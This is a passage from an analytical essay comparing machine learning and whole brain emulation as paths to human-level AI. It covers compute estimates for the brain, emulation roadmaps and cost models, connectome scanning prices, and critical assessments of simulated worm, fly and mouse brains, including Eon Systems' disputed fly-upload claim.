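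Marcus can claim some credit for this. So can people who think known algorithms are enough, because symbolic software is much older than deep learning, and a hybrid of the two combines known algorithms. The dispute is now mostly about how much of the symbolic structure people have to design and whether the hybrids will become reliable. In September 2026, Marcus still disputed that Astra was a general intelligence, the Spanish newspaper *Expansión* reported.

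### Has human-level AI already arrived?

Others think it was. After Astra's release, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI", or artificial general intelligence, "has arrived". Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said he personally thought "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither gave a definition or a test. Both men also have a commercial interest in the answer, and Huang's post also advertised another 400,000 processors.

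ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. By that standard, it declined to call Astra AGI despite the near-perfect score. Faisal reports that ARC Prize's next benchmark, planned for early 2027, will test whether systems can create new ideas. A further test makes sense if each benchmark covers only part of intelligence. Critics may see it as changing the standard after a system has met it, but that is harder to argue because ARC Prize said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

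Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story* cites two other views. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor, uses "jagged AGI" for systems that are superhuman in some areas and unreliable in others. Manolo Remiddi would reserve "AGI" for systems whose output people can trust without checking. Remiddi's standard is too strict, since few people would meet it, but employers do expect a competent person to notice most of their own mistakes and to improve over months in a job.

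Nobody has yet shown that an existing system can do roughly all the intellectual work a person can. A system that outperforms people on many hard tasks still falls short of that standard if it can't learn an ordinary job and do it dependably. The sceptics' case has narrowed a great deal, though, from broad claims about reasoning and novelty to a few abilities that short benchmarks measure poorly. If Huang and Brockman are right, machine learning has already reached human-level AI before emulation. Even then, OpenAI would have to disclose how it trained Astra to show that the algorithms known before it were enough.

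## Engineering estimates: computing power, money and time

One way to judge whether machine learning or brain emulation is closer to human-level AI is to estimate what each needs and compare that with what people can build and afford. Estimates for machine learning usually start from the brain's computing power, while those for emulation start from the amount of detail in a brain and the price of scanning it.

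### Computing power to match a brain

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, estimated how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform the brain's tasks. He wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that wanted to know when advanced AI might arrive, and he consulted more than 30 experts. His main method adds up the cost of modelling the brain's signals. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. On average, each receives a signal between once every ten seconds and once a second, and a computer might need 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each signal:

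$$(10^{14}\text{ to }10^{15}) \times (0.1\text{ to }1) \times (1\text{ to }100) = 10^{13}\text{ to }10^{17}\ \text{FLOP/s}$$

Another method estimates the computing power needed to match a part of the brain whose job machines can already partly do, such as the retina or the visual cortex, then scales that estimate up to the whole brain. Carlsmith gave this method less weight, because nobody is sure of everything the visual cortex does and the retina differs from the rest of the brain.

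Physics suggests an upper limit on the computing power needed to match the brain. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit takes at least kT ln 2 joules, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvin. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If each FLOP in an equivalent computation corresponds to at least one erased bit, matching the brain can't require more than 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Carlsmith didn't consider this argument conclusive, but he thought the requirement was unlikely to exceed this limit.

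He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough, and gave less than a 10 per cent chance that the task needs more than 10²¹. A machine might do the same tasks with less computation than the brain uses, so neither figure is a minimum. Both figures assume that somebody has the right software, and that memory and the links between processors do not slow the machine down.

In 2020 one common AI processor, the V100, performed about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and cost about $10,000, so ten of them would have reached the central figure for about $100,000. If Carlsmith is roughly right, computers big enough to run a human-level system already existed. Producing the software is much more expensive, because training a network means running it a huge number of times. Carlsmith's example is an image classifier that needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to label one picture and took about 10¹⁹, a billion times as many,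 to train.

### One lifetime of learning

A person also has to be trained. Someone who has lived for 10⁹ seconds is about 32 years old, so the brain's total computation up to that age is

$$10^{15}\ \text{FLOP/s} \times 10^{9}\ \text{s} = 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶. How these totals compare with the computation a human brain performs over a lifetime depends heavily on the estimate used for the brain's computing power.

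| Brain's computing power (FLOP/s) | Total by age 32 (FLOP) | GPT-4's training, in lifetimes | Grok 4's training, in lifetimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 2,000 | 50,000 |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 20 | 500 |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 0.2 | 5 |
| 10²¹ | 10³⁰ | 0.00002 | 0.0005 |

By Carlsmith's central estimate, GPT-4's training used twenty lifetimes' worth of brain computation, yet GPT-4 couldn't do the whole range of an adult's intellectual work. This may be because the brain does more computing than Carlsmith estimated, or because gradient descent learns less from each FLOP than the brain's learning rule does. A single lifetime may also be the wrong thing to count, because a newborn's brain, unlike an untrained network, doesn't start out random.

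Evolution is the largest item that the lifetime sum omits. Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's who used his work in her own forecasts, put the computation done by all nervous systems over evolutionary history at about 10⁴¹ FLOP. The estimate multiplies roughly a billion years, or 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds, by about 10²⁵ FLOP/s for all the animals alive at any one time. No conceivable training run could match that. But evolution was selecting for survival and reproduction, to which intelligence was only one means among many, and the small size of the genome limits how much of the result a baby can inherit. Engineers also get some of evolution's results by training on text that humans wrote. A human-level training run could therefore need almost anywhere between 10²⁴ and 10⁴¹ FLOP, or even less with better algorithms.

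Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, rejects this way of forecasting. In his 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*, aimed mainly at Cotra's forecast, he argues that the computing power a machine needs falls as its designers find better algorithms, and that no measurement of the brain can show how good those algorithms will be in a particular year. He parodies the method by imagining someone who notes that the brain uses 20 watts and concludes that human-level AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. He also recalls that in 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec compared brains with computers and expected human-level machines by about 2010.

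This seems right as an objection to using the lifetime sum to predict when human-level AI will arrive. Anyone who expected it as soon as a training run passed 10²⁴ FLOP would have expected it by the time of GPT-4. The objection is weaker against Carlsmith, who claims only that certain amounts of computing would be enough with the right software.

The estimate also bears on whether known algorithms are enough. If 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is about right, people learn with far less computation than current systems use, and known algorithms need more computing power and data to compensate. Forecasts based on computing power now centre on the 2030s, according to Sarma and colleagues, who warn that the most influential models lack independent validation.

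### The eleven levels of the 2008 roadmap

An emulation has to reproduce the brain's mechanism as well as its abilities, so the computing power it needs depends on how much of that mechanism it must include. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) set out eleven possible levels of detail, adapted from a list that the neuroscientist John Fiala presented at their 2007 workshop in Oxford. At level 1 a model contains only high-level representations of information, as in early AI programs, and at level 11 it includes quantum interactions between particles. The paper gives full figures for levels 3 to 10.

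| Level | What the model tracks | Storage (terabytes) | Processing (FLOP/s) | Earliest year for $1 million of processing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 50 | 10¹⁵ | 2008–2023 |
| 4 | Each neuron's firing and each synapse's state | 8,000 | 10¹⁸ | 2019–2042 |
| 5 | Ion channels, currents and voltages inside each neuron | 10,000 | 10²² | 2033–2068 |
| 6 | Concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters | 10⁶ | 10²⁵ | 2044–2087 |
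| 7 | Protein concentrations and gene expression | 10⁷ | 10²⁶ | 2048–2093 |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | 10⁸ | 10²⁷ | 2052–2100 |
| 9 | Where those complexes are in the cell | 10⁹ | 10³⁰ | 2063–2119 |
| 10 | Individual molecules | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 10⁴³ | 2111–2201 |

The processing figures come from simple multiplication. At level 5 the model divides the brain's neurons into 10¹⁵ small compartments, performs 1,000 operations on each one per step, and takes 10,000 steps a second, which makes 10²² FLOP/s. (The roadmap's own inputs for level 4 multiply to 10¹⁹ rather than the 10¹⁸ it prints, if every connection needs its own update.)

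The earlier year in each range assumes that processing power per dollar grows tenfold every 3.7 years, the trend for supercomputers at the time. The later year assumes 6.4 years, the trend for ordinary computers. A tenfold error in the processing power required therefore shifts a date by only a few years, and raising the budget from $1 million to $1 billion brings it forward by 11 or 19 years. Storage was not the main obstacle, since $1 million would buy enough for level 5 by 2019.

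Nobody knows what level of detail an emulation needs. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation is feasible only if the brain has what physicists call scale separation. This means that small-scale events affect the larger scale only through a few summary quantities. Physicists can predict a laser's light without following every atom because lasers have this property, but turbulent water lacks it, and a model that leaves out the small eddies gets the large ones wrong. In the brain, the division might lie at the synapse, where a simple rule for signals and strengths could replace the chemistry, or at the level of molecular concentrations. Sandberg and Bostrom also cite an experiment in which stimulating individual neurons influenced an animal's decisions about what it sensed, so small disturbances can sometimes grow into differences in behaviour.

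In an informal poll, most of the workshop participants placed the necessary level between 4 and 6. Two thought a coarser model might do, and two thought the first emulations might need level 8 or 9. Level 6 needs ten million times the processing power of level 4, which delays the earliest date by 25 to 45 years. Coarser models need less computing power, but their builders have to understand more about the brain to know what they can leave out. Researchers could find the right level by running the same small brain at several levels of detail and checking where the behaviour starts to differ.

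In the 2026 essay *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons, who helped produce the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, estimates more recently that simulating a human brain with the simplest possible neurons would take about 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, 1 to 3 million gigabytes of memory and 20,000 graphics processors. AI companies already run larger clusters. But the processors would spend most of their time moving data, the same problem that made a 2024 simulation at Fudan University run 120 times slower than a real brain.

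### Sandberg's model and the year 2064

The roadmap gives dates for hardware only. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, added scanning and neuroscience and treated all three as uncertain. In his model, an emulation arrives when the last of the three is ready:

$$T_{\text{emulation}} = \max\left(T_{\text{hardware}},\ T_{\text{scanning}},\ T_{\text{neuroscience}}\right)$$

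A Monte Carlo model draws random values for the uncertain inputs, calculates the result, and repeats this many times to see how the results spread out. Sandberg drew the following inputs:

- the level of detail, centred on detailed electrophysiology, with a spread of about one level;
- the hardware budget, from $1 million to $1 billion, with each tenfold step equally likely;
- the future growth of computing power, from S-shaped curves fitted to random samples of historical data;
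- the year when serious work on brain-scale scanning begins, at any time in the following 30 years;
- the time from that start to a working scanner, about 10 years with a standard deviation of 10;
- the time from the same start until neuroscientists can turn a scan into a running model, with a standard deviation of 30 years.

Suppose that in one run, computers can meet the randomly drawn level within the drawn budget by 2045. Serious work starts in 2030. The scanner takes 12 years, so it is ready in 2042, and the neuroscience takes 25, so it is finished in 2055. The run counts as an arrival in 2055, the latest of the three dates.

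Across 100,000 runs, the median date for emulation was 2064, and half of the dates fell between 2053 and 2080. Only 2.4 per cent came before 2040. Hardware arrived last in 56 per cent of cases, neuroscience in 35 per cent and scanning in 8 per cent. The median covers only successful runs, and in a fifth of all runs computers never became powerful enough. Sandberg also assumed that the problem of interpreting a scan can be solved. So 2064 is his median date if emulation ever arrives, and an unconditional median would be later.

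If hardware is the last requirement for brain emulation to arrive, people get plenty of warning from emulated animals, and the first human emulation is barely affordable. If neuroscience comes last, computers may already be powerful enough to run a great many copies as soon as the first human emulation works. Energy could be another limit, since most of the successful scenarios used far more power than a biological brain, and a few used more than the world's electricity production.

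On his blog Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson complained that in the model, the price of computing soon reaches a floor. He was discussing an earlier version with a median of 2059, in which the price neared that floor by about 2040 and half the runs never got enough computing power. Sandberg then switched to a different set of historical data, which gave the later median but far fewer failed runs, and also tried a version in which growth continues exponentially.

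Sandberg said readers should take the predictions with "a great deal of salt", because they mostly combine his own guesses. One of his guesses was that industrial-scale brain scanning could begin at any time from 2014, but it had not begun by 2025. Removing the runs in which it began earlier would push the median later, though by less than the delay itself, because hardware is the bottleneck in most runs.

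### The price of a connectome

Completed connectomes give some evidence of what scanning costs. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the first connectome, of the worm, cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron in 2025 dollars. Recent work on larval zebrafish costs roughly $100 per neuron. At that price a mouse brain would cost $7 billion, but mouse neurons are much larger and more branched, so each would probably cost more.

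In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, estimated the cost of a complete mouse connectome. According to Schons, imaging would cost $200–300 million and use 20 electron microscopes for about five years. Human proofreading of the traced neurons would cost another $7–21 billion, at least 96 per cent of the total, and the whole project would take up to 17 years. A person can need 40 hours or more to check one mouse neuron. At that rate, checking 70 million neurons would take 1.4 million working years.

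Schons now thinks a mouse connectome is possible in about five years for $100 million, thanks to three techniques.

In expansion microscopy, technicians infuse brain tissue with a polymer, similar to the absorbent material in nappies, that swells in water and enlarges the tissue up to twenty times in each direction. An ordinary light microscope can't separate details closer than about 200 nanometres, but after a twentyfold expansion this corresponds to 10 nanometres of the original tissue. Light microscopes are much faster than electron microscopes, and they can show fluorescent labels attached to particular proteins, while electron microscopes produce only shades of grey.

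The non-profit E11 Bio has developed protein barcodes that make neurons easier to tell apart. Each neuron produces its own random combination of marker proteins, which coloured antibodies reveal. When a thin branch disappears in one section and a similar one appears in the next, software can compare their colours instead of relying on their shapes.

PATHFINDER, which Google Research released in 2025, improves the tracing itself. Its neural network learned from thousands of neurons that people had checked. When the tracing software proposes joining two fragments, the network scores how closely the result resembles a real neuron and rejects implausible joins. Schons credits it with cutting human proofreading by a factor of about 80.

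Applying that factor to the Wellcome figures would reduce the cost of proofreading to between $90 million and $260 million. With imaging at its old price, the total would still be about $290–560 million, so Schons's $100 million also depends on cheaper imaging or on barcodes removing most of the remaining checks. In the same essay, he estimates that a first mouse connectome would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, which looks easier to defend. Both figures are forecasts, and the largest piece of mouse brain densely reconstructed so far is one cubic millimetre, about 0.2 per cent of the whole. Proofreaders have finished only a small fraction of its neurons. The US National Institutes of Health has a programme to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to build the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033.

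Schons puts the cost of a mouse connectome at $100 million, or $1.43 per neuron. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons, so a human connectome would cost about $120 billion if cost scales with the number of neurons. If cost scales with volume instead, because microscopes scan tissue, it would be $220–330 billion, since a human brain has 2,200 to 3,300 times the volume of a mouse brain. Storage also scales with volume. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, Zanichelli and colleagues expect a mouse brain to need about one exabyte (a billion gigabytes) and a human brain 2,000 to 2,800 exabytes, although the best compression methods might reduce this by a factor of up to 128. Scanning a human brain within ten years would take about 30,000 electron microscopes at their current speed.

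Schons extrapolates that the first human connectome would cost about $100 billion and each later one tens of billions, since the microscopes would already be in place. A $1 billion connectome would require a cost of about one cent per neuron.

### What a scan still leaves out

Even with unlimited funds, nobody could turn such a scan into a working brain today. Electron microscope images largely miss the molecules that set the strength of each synapse. Expansion microscopy can label some of these molecules, but nobody knows how many labels an emulation requires. Schons warns that it could require hundreds.

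Neuromodulators are harder. These are chemicals, including hundreds of small proteins called neuropeptides, that change how neurons respond, often for much longer than an ordinary signal lasts. A wiring diagram doesn't show where they go or what they do there. Researchers have sensors for only a few of them in living animals, and most brain models leave them out.

Plasticity is also a problem because a dead brain shows its synapses at only one moment. Researchers have to watch synapses change to learn the rules that govern those changes, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no substantial data of this kind even for the larval zebrafish, one of the easiest animals to observe. A model with the wrong rules might behave correctly for a few minutes and then fail to learn, or gradually lose its memories. Such an emulation would lack continual learning, as current machine-learning systems do.

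Recording the living brain would help to fill these gaps, but current methods fall far short. Capturing every human neuron 200 times a second would produce about 17 trillion measurements a second. The best optical recordings cover about a million neurons. Even at the 20 images a second that Schons quotes, they would produce about 20 million measurements a second, nearly a million times too few. *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century* (2014) named the development of tiny probes to collect data inside a living brain as one of the two biggest uncertainties. Zanichelli and colleagues think that recording a human brain at the level of single cells will probably never be possible, for physical and ethical reasons.

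A human emulation would therefore depend on their plan to infer function from structure. Schons calls this approach speculative and surprisingly underexplored, and thinks studies costing tens of millions of dollars could establish what data it needs. He expects an accurate emulation of a fly or a larval zebrafish within three to eight years. If that works, he suggests budgets of about $1 billion for a mouse in the 2030s and tens of billions for a human by the late 2040s. The human budget is lower than his estimate for a first human connectome at current prices, so it depends on scanning getting much cheaper. He also says the costs could easily be ten times higher, and that the human emulation could take another 20 to 50 years. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* likewise puts the goal a few decades away.

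Schons expects the first human model to combine data from many brains, so his dates are for a generic brain simulation rather than an emulation in the strict sense, which would copy a particular person. Such a simulation could still count as human-level AI, but reproducing an individual's memories would come later, if at all.

### Spending on the two routes

In January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced plans to invest $500 billion in data centres over four years. Spread evenly, that would pay for about one human connectome a year at $120 billion each. Much of this capacity will serve customers rather than train models, and announced plans aren't always carried out. Even so, nobody has proposed anything comparable for brain emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on its goals, and probably no more than 5,000 including neighbouring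 fields. The leading project to record activity in a zebrafish brain and then map that same brain has cost a little over $10 million since 2019. Schons thinks the first serious attempt at a complete small-brain emulation would cost about $100 million, one five-thousandth of the announced data-centre budget.

The late dates estimated for emulation are therefore partly due to low spending, and a government or a rich donor could bring a mouse connectome forward by years. More money would help less with the rest of the work. Schons points out that chemistry limits how quickly tissue can be fixed and stained, that much of the skill comes only from years of practice, and that dozens of steps must succeed in sequence. For the same reasons, he doubts that AI will speed up the whole process as much as it speeds up tracing.

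Machine learning companies can also sell each model while they work on the next one, and the revenue covers part of their spending. A mouse connectome would be valuable to neuroscientists but would bring in little money to pay for a human one.

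## Experiments: what copied and simulated brains can do

Even a cheap connectome would be of little use for emulation unless a model built from it behaved like the animal. Researchers have tested such models for a worm and a fruit fly, whose wiring they know almost completely. They know the detailed wiring of only a small piece of the mouse brain, and even less of the human brain, so builders of larger models use rules to fill in most of the connections.

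### The worm

Researchers still can't use the wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* to predict reliably how activity spreads through its brain, even though the worm has only 302 neurons. John White, Sydney Brenner and two colleagues published the diagram in 1986, after piecing it together from electron microscope images of several worms. It contains about 5,000 chemical synapses between neurons and 600 gap junctions, where current passes directly from one cell to the next. A laptop can simulate a network of this size, so computing power is not the obstacle.

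In 2023 a Princeton group led by Andrew Leifer tested whether a worm's wiring diagram predicts how its neurons affect one another. They genetically modified worms so that a pulse of light could activate one neuron at a time, and filmed the other neurons to see which responded. Across 23,433 pairs of neurons, the responses differed from those of a model based on the wiring diagram, partly because neurons also release neuropeptides, which drift to cells that the releasing neuron has no synapse with. In mutant worms that could not release these chemicals normally, some of the responses disappeared.

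Like other connectomes, the diagram lacks synapse strengths, and it often doesn't show whether a synapse excites or inhibits, because that depends on the receptors of the receiving cell. The voltage of most worm neurons rises and falls smoothly rather than in all-or-nothing spikes, so a modeller needs a response curve for each type of cell, and physiologists have measured only some of these curves.

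People nonetheless announced that the worm had been uploaded. In 2014 a member of OpenWorm, a volunteer project to simulate the worm, used a simplified version of its connectome to drive a Lego robot. A sonar sensor stood in for the worm's nose, and the robot stopped near obstacles. A one-line program could have done the same, so the robot's behaviour was little evidence that the network worked like a worm's brain.

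### A fly brain with one adjustable number

A fly's brain has more than 400 times as many neurons, yet a very simple model of it has done surprisingly well. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 neurons and about 50 million synapses from the FlyWire connectome of an adult fly. Every neuron is the same integrate-and-fire unit, with a resting voltage of −52 millivolts, a threshold of −45 and a time constant of 20 milliseconds. Its input, g, fades with a time constant of 5 milliseconds. Whenever neuron j fires, the input to neuron i jumps by

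$$\Delta g_i = W\, s_j\, n_{ij}$$

where n is the number of synapses from j to i. The sign s is 1 if neuron j excites and −1 if it inhibits, according to software that predicts each neuron's chemical transmitter from the microscope images. W, the effect of a single synapse, is the only number that the researchers adjusted. They set it at 0.275 millivolts and took everything else from the connectome or from earlier work on flies.

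If a resting neuron receives a single burst of simultaneous signals, its voltage peaks about 9 milliseconds later, having risen by 16 per cent of the jump in g. The neuron must rise by 7 millivolts to fire, so it needs a jump in g of about 44 millivolts, which takes about 162 excitatory synapses. Fewer synapses are enough if the signals keep coming.

The main test simulated feeding. A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with, and the motor neuron MN9 lifts the largest segment. When the researchers made the model's sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times a second, MN9 fired in every run. When they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 fired in only 1 of 100 runs, so the response depends on the fly's particular wiring.

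To find the neurons in between, they silenced the 200 most active ones in turn and checked whether MN9 fired less. Earlier experiments had found ten types of neuron that respond to sugar and can trigger feeding. In the model, all ten responded to sugar and eight could activate MN9. A living fly needs five of these types to respond normally to sugar, and the model identified three of them.

They also ran a broader test, using light to activate 106 types of neuron in living flies. The table compares the results with the model's predictions.

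| | Proboscis extended | Proboscis did not extend |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 types | 1 type |
| Model predicted no extension | 4 types | 91 types |

The model was right about 101 types, or 95 per cent. But most of these neurons don't move the proboscis, so always predicting no movement would have been right for 92 types, or 87 per cent. More impressively, ten of the model's 11 predictions of movement were correct, although it missed four of the 14 types that did cause movement.

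The accuracy figure that people usually quote, 91 per cent, covers all 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could check against experiments, including these 106. Without them the figure is 84 per cent, or about 49 out of 58. Both figures are the share of predictions about particular neurons and responses in the taste and grooming circuits that agreed with the experiments. They don't measure how much of a fly's behaviour or brain activity the model reproduces. Shiu and colleagues thought that even the model's firing rates were unlikely to be accurate.

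The best evidence for the model comes from predictions about results nobody yet knew. Earlier work suggested that one group of taste neurons, Ir94e, attracts flies to weak salt. The model predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding, though not when the sugar was strong, and experiments confirmed both parts. In the grooming circuit, two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect to the same cell through 103 and 78 synapses. The model correctly predicted that only the first group would activate the cell strongly. Someone looking only at these connections would probably have expected both groups to do so.

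The model got a cell type called Phantom wrong, probably because every neuron in the model is silent until something excites it. Activating an inhibitory neuron on its own therefore does nothing, whereas in a living brain it might silence a second inhibitory neuron and so release a third neuron from inhibition. The model also missed the role of a type called Usnea, which seems to depend on neuropeptides. The model leaves these out, as the wiring-based models of the worm did.

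The fly model was given easier tests than those done in worms, so its better results don't show that wiring matters more in flies than in worms. Shiu and colleagues mostly asked whether a particular neuron would respond in two well-studied circuits, while the Princeton group compared responses across the worm's whole head.

Also in 2024, Janne Lappalainen and colleagues used machine learning to estimate properties of neurons that the connectome doesn't record. They built a network of 64 types of neuron from the fly's visual system and took the connections from the wiring data. That left 734 unknown numbers, such as how quickly each type responds. They set these by training the network to detect motion in videos, without fitting it to any recordings of fly neurons. The trained network's activity matched recordings from dozens of experiments. The method should help emulation researchers wherever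 they can guess what a circuit is for, but most parts of a brain have no single task that a copy could be trained on.

### Eon Systems' virtual fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Philip Shiu works, released videos of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae and then eats. Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes the work much more cautiously, as a combination of existing models.

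The simulation runs in steps of 15 milliseconds. When the virtual fly touches sugar or collects virtual dust, the software activates the matching sensory neurons in Shiu's brain model. It then reads the activity of a few output neurons and converts it into a command such as "turn left" or "groom". Controllers in the simulated body carry out the command, and the next step begins with what the fly now senses.

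| Part | Source |
|---|---|
| Connections among about 140,000 brain neurons | FlyWire connectome |
| Behaviour of each neuron | Shiu's model, with identical neurons |
| Visual system | Lappalainen's trained model, with little effect on behaviour |
| How strongly the virtual world activates sensory neurons | Eon's own choices |
| Conversion of brain activity into commands | A few of more than 1,000 output neurons, with settings chosen by hand |
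| Walking movements | Controllers trained to imitate real flies |
| Body | NeuroMechFly, a published model with 87 joints, based on an X-ray scan of a fly |
| Nerve cord (the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord) | Not simulated |

So the connectome helps to choose what the simulated fly does, and trained software produces the movements. In a living fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord turn the brain's commands into leg movements. The essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that a short script (groom if there is dust, eat if there is sugar, otherwise walk) could replace the whole brain model and produce much the same video. *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* (2026), from the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes brain emulation, argues that even a random signal could produce what looks like fly behaviour in a body already able to walk.

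This is a decisive objection to the videos as evidence of an upload, but not to Shiu's model, which had already passed its own tests. A different virtual fly supports the same objection. HHMI Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes one that walks, steers by sight and, unlike Eon's, can fly. It is controlled by a neural network that was trained on the movements of real flies and contains no copy of any part of a fly's brain.

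Eon's accuracy claims were also misleading. Andregg claimed "91% behavior accuracy", and Futurism reported 95 per cent accuracy for the model's predictions of movement. These figures match those in Shiu's paper, where 91 per cent of all predictions and 95 per cent of those about the proboscis were right. Neither figure measures how closely the virtual fly behaves like a real one, and Eon's technical account contains no such measurement.

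The Verge's *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer* (2026) asked independent scientists about the claim. Shahab Bakhtiari of the University of Montreal said that the technical account came late and was still not enough to validate it. Alexander Bates, who studies fly brains at Harvard, wanted comparisons with real flies on clearly defined measures. Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon said that Eon was "not even close" to capturing the full brain, because its model lacked neurotransmitters and the strengths of connections. Nayebi's criticism is partly unfair, since the model uses predicted neurotransmitters and estimates connection strengths from synapse counts, but nobody has measured the actual strengths.

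Some of the criticism came from people close to Eon. According to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, Kenneth Hayworth, a co-founder of the Brain Preservation Foundation who advises the company, had told it not to claim an upload without very good evidence. Andregg stood by the claim and told The Verge that uploading comes in degrees. If so, Shiu's model was already a partial upload in 2024, before it had a body, and so is any brain model that uses some real anatomy.

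### The male fly's nervous system

The nerve cord is no longer missing for lack of data. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025), in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, mapped a male fly's brain and nerve cord together, with the neck between them intact. *Cell* published the final version in September 2026. Another group had published a map of a fly's brain and nerve cord in *Nature* that June, according to AZoLifeSciences' *New Open Access Connectome Unveils Intricate Fruit Fly Neural Connections* (2026).

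Seven electron microscopes took 13 months to image 0.082 cubic millimetres of the male's tissue. A neural network traced the neurons, and people then spent about 44 working years correcting the tracing. The map contains 166,691 neurons, which Berg and colleagues believe are essentially all that anyone could trace. They sorted the neurons into 11,691 types and found a match in earlier maps for 97.5 per cent of the cells.

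The connections are much less complete than the neurons. The software found about 312 million receiving sites, but only 40.1 per cent of the connections have both ends on a neuron that people have checked. Many of the rest end on thin twigs that nobody has attached to a cell. The software also misses about 19 per cent of the real sites, and about 18 per cent of those it reports are false. Such gaps and errors are normal for connectomes, and Berg and colleagues consider their map at least as complete as earlier ones. A model like Shiu's can compensate for the gaps by making every synapse a little stronger if they are spread evenly, but not if they are concentrated in certain types of neuron.

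Only 4.8 per cent of the cell types in the male's central brain are specific to males or clearly different in form from the female's, yet males court and fight in ways that females don't. A model could therefore have nearly all the right cell types and still get important behaviour wrong.

After the map's release, people posted videos of the fly connectome playing Doom, Minecraft and Beat Saber, a game of slicing blocks in time to music. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined the code behind such projects and found that in most of those he could check, the connectome did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The creator of the Beat Saber version said it had been trained heavily on one song and could not play others. Some projects put a flexible trained network on top of the connectome, while others trained the connectome's own weights with backpropagation.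 Mineault says the connectome is then irrelevant, because training can make many networks play a game.

### A cubic millimetre of mouse

The MICrONS project, which published its results in 2025, densely reconstructed a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex. The researchers showed a living mouse videos while recording the activity of about 75,000 of its neurons. They then sectioned and imaged the same tissue, which contained more than 200,000 cells and about 523 million synapses. They therefore have both the wiring and a record of what the neurons did for part of one brain.

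Emulation researchers need this kind of data to infer a neuron's function from its structure. One early finding was that neurons with similar responses to images are more likely to connect, even when they are not close neighbours. This rule helps, but it describes averages and doesn't give the strength of any particular synapse.

The models that best predict this activity don't use the wiring. Members of the same project trained a neural network on recordings from several mice watching videos. It could predict how neurons would respond to new videos and to kinds of image absent from its training, such as moving dots. With a little extra data, it could do the same for a new mouse. Its creators call it a digital twin, but its internal connections are not those of a mouse, so by Zanichelli and colleagues' definition it is a simulation, not an emulation. It covers only vision and doesn't make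 decisions or move a body.

At the end of 2025, the Allen Institute and a group in Japan simulated the whole mouse cortex on the supercomputer Fugaku, with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion synapses. The neurons had branches and ion channels, so they were far more realistic than those in Shiu's fly model. But no one has a connectome of a mouse cortex, so they created the wiring from databases that combine measurements from many animals. The main result was that a computer could run a model of this size and detail.

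### Models as large as a human brain

In 2013, Markus Diesmann of the Jülich Research Centre in Germany and colleagues in Japan ran an even larger model, with 1.73 billion simple neurons and 10.4 trillion connections, on Fugaku's predecessor, the K computer. The computer took 40 minutes to simulate one second of activity. The Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, citing *New Scientist*, reports that Diesmann's team has now shown that a network with 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections can run on JUPITER, Europe's most powerful supercomputer. That is about the size of the human cerebral cortex.

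| Model | Neurons | Source of the connections | What the builders tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shiu's fly brain | 127,400 | Scan of one fly | 164 predictions about neurons and responses |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku | 9 million | Averages from many mice | Mainly whether the computer could run it |
| K computer, 2013 | 1.73 billion | Random | Whether the computer could run it |
| Cortex-sized network on JUPITER | 20 billion | Models of smaller regions | Whether the computer could run it |

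The smallest model in the table is the only one that researchers have checked in detail against the brain it copies. The larger ones lack the information to make such a check worthwhile. A person's genes, development and experience shape the pattern of 100 trillion connections in their brain. Builders of brain-sized simulations don't have that pattern, so they generate one from a fairly short set of rules. Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex told *New Scientist* that scientists can make simulations the size of a brain but not simulations of the brain.

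Large models can still be useful. Diesmann argues that large networks do things that small ones can't, and that researchers can study these behaviors only at full size. If the exact wiring turned out to matter little, such a model might show some general abilities of a brain, though none has yet.

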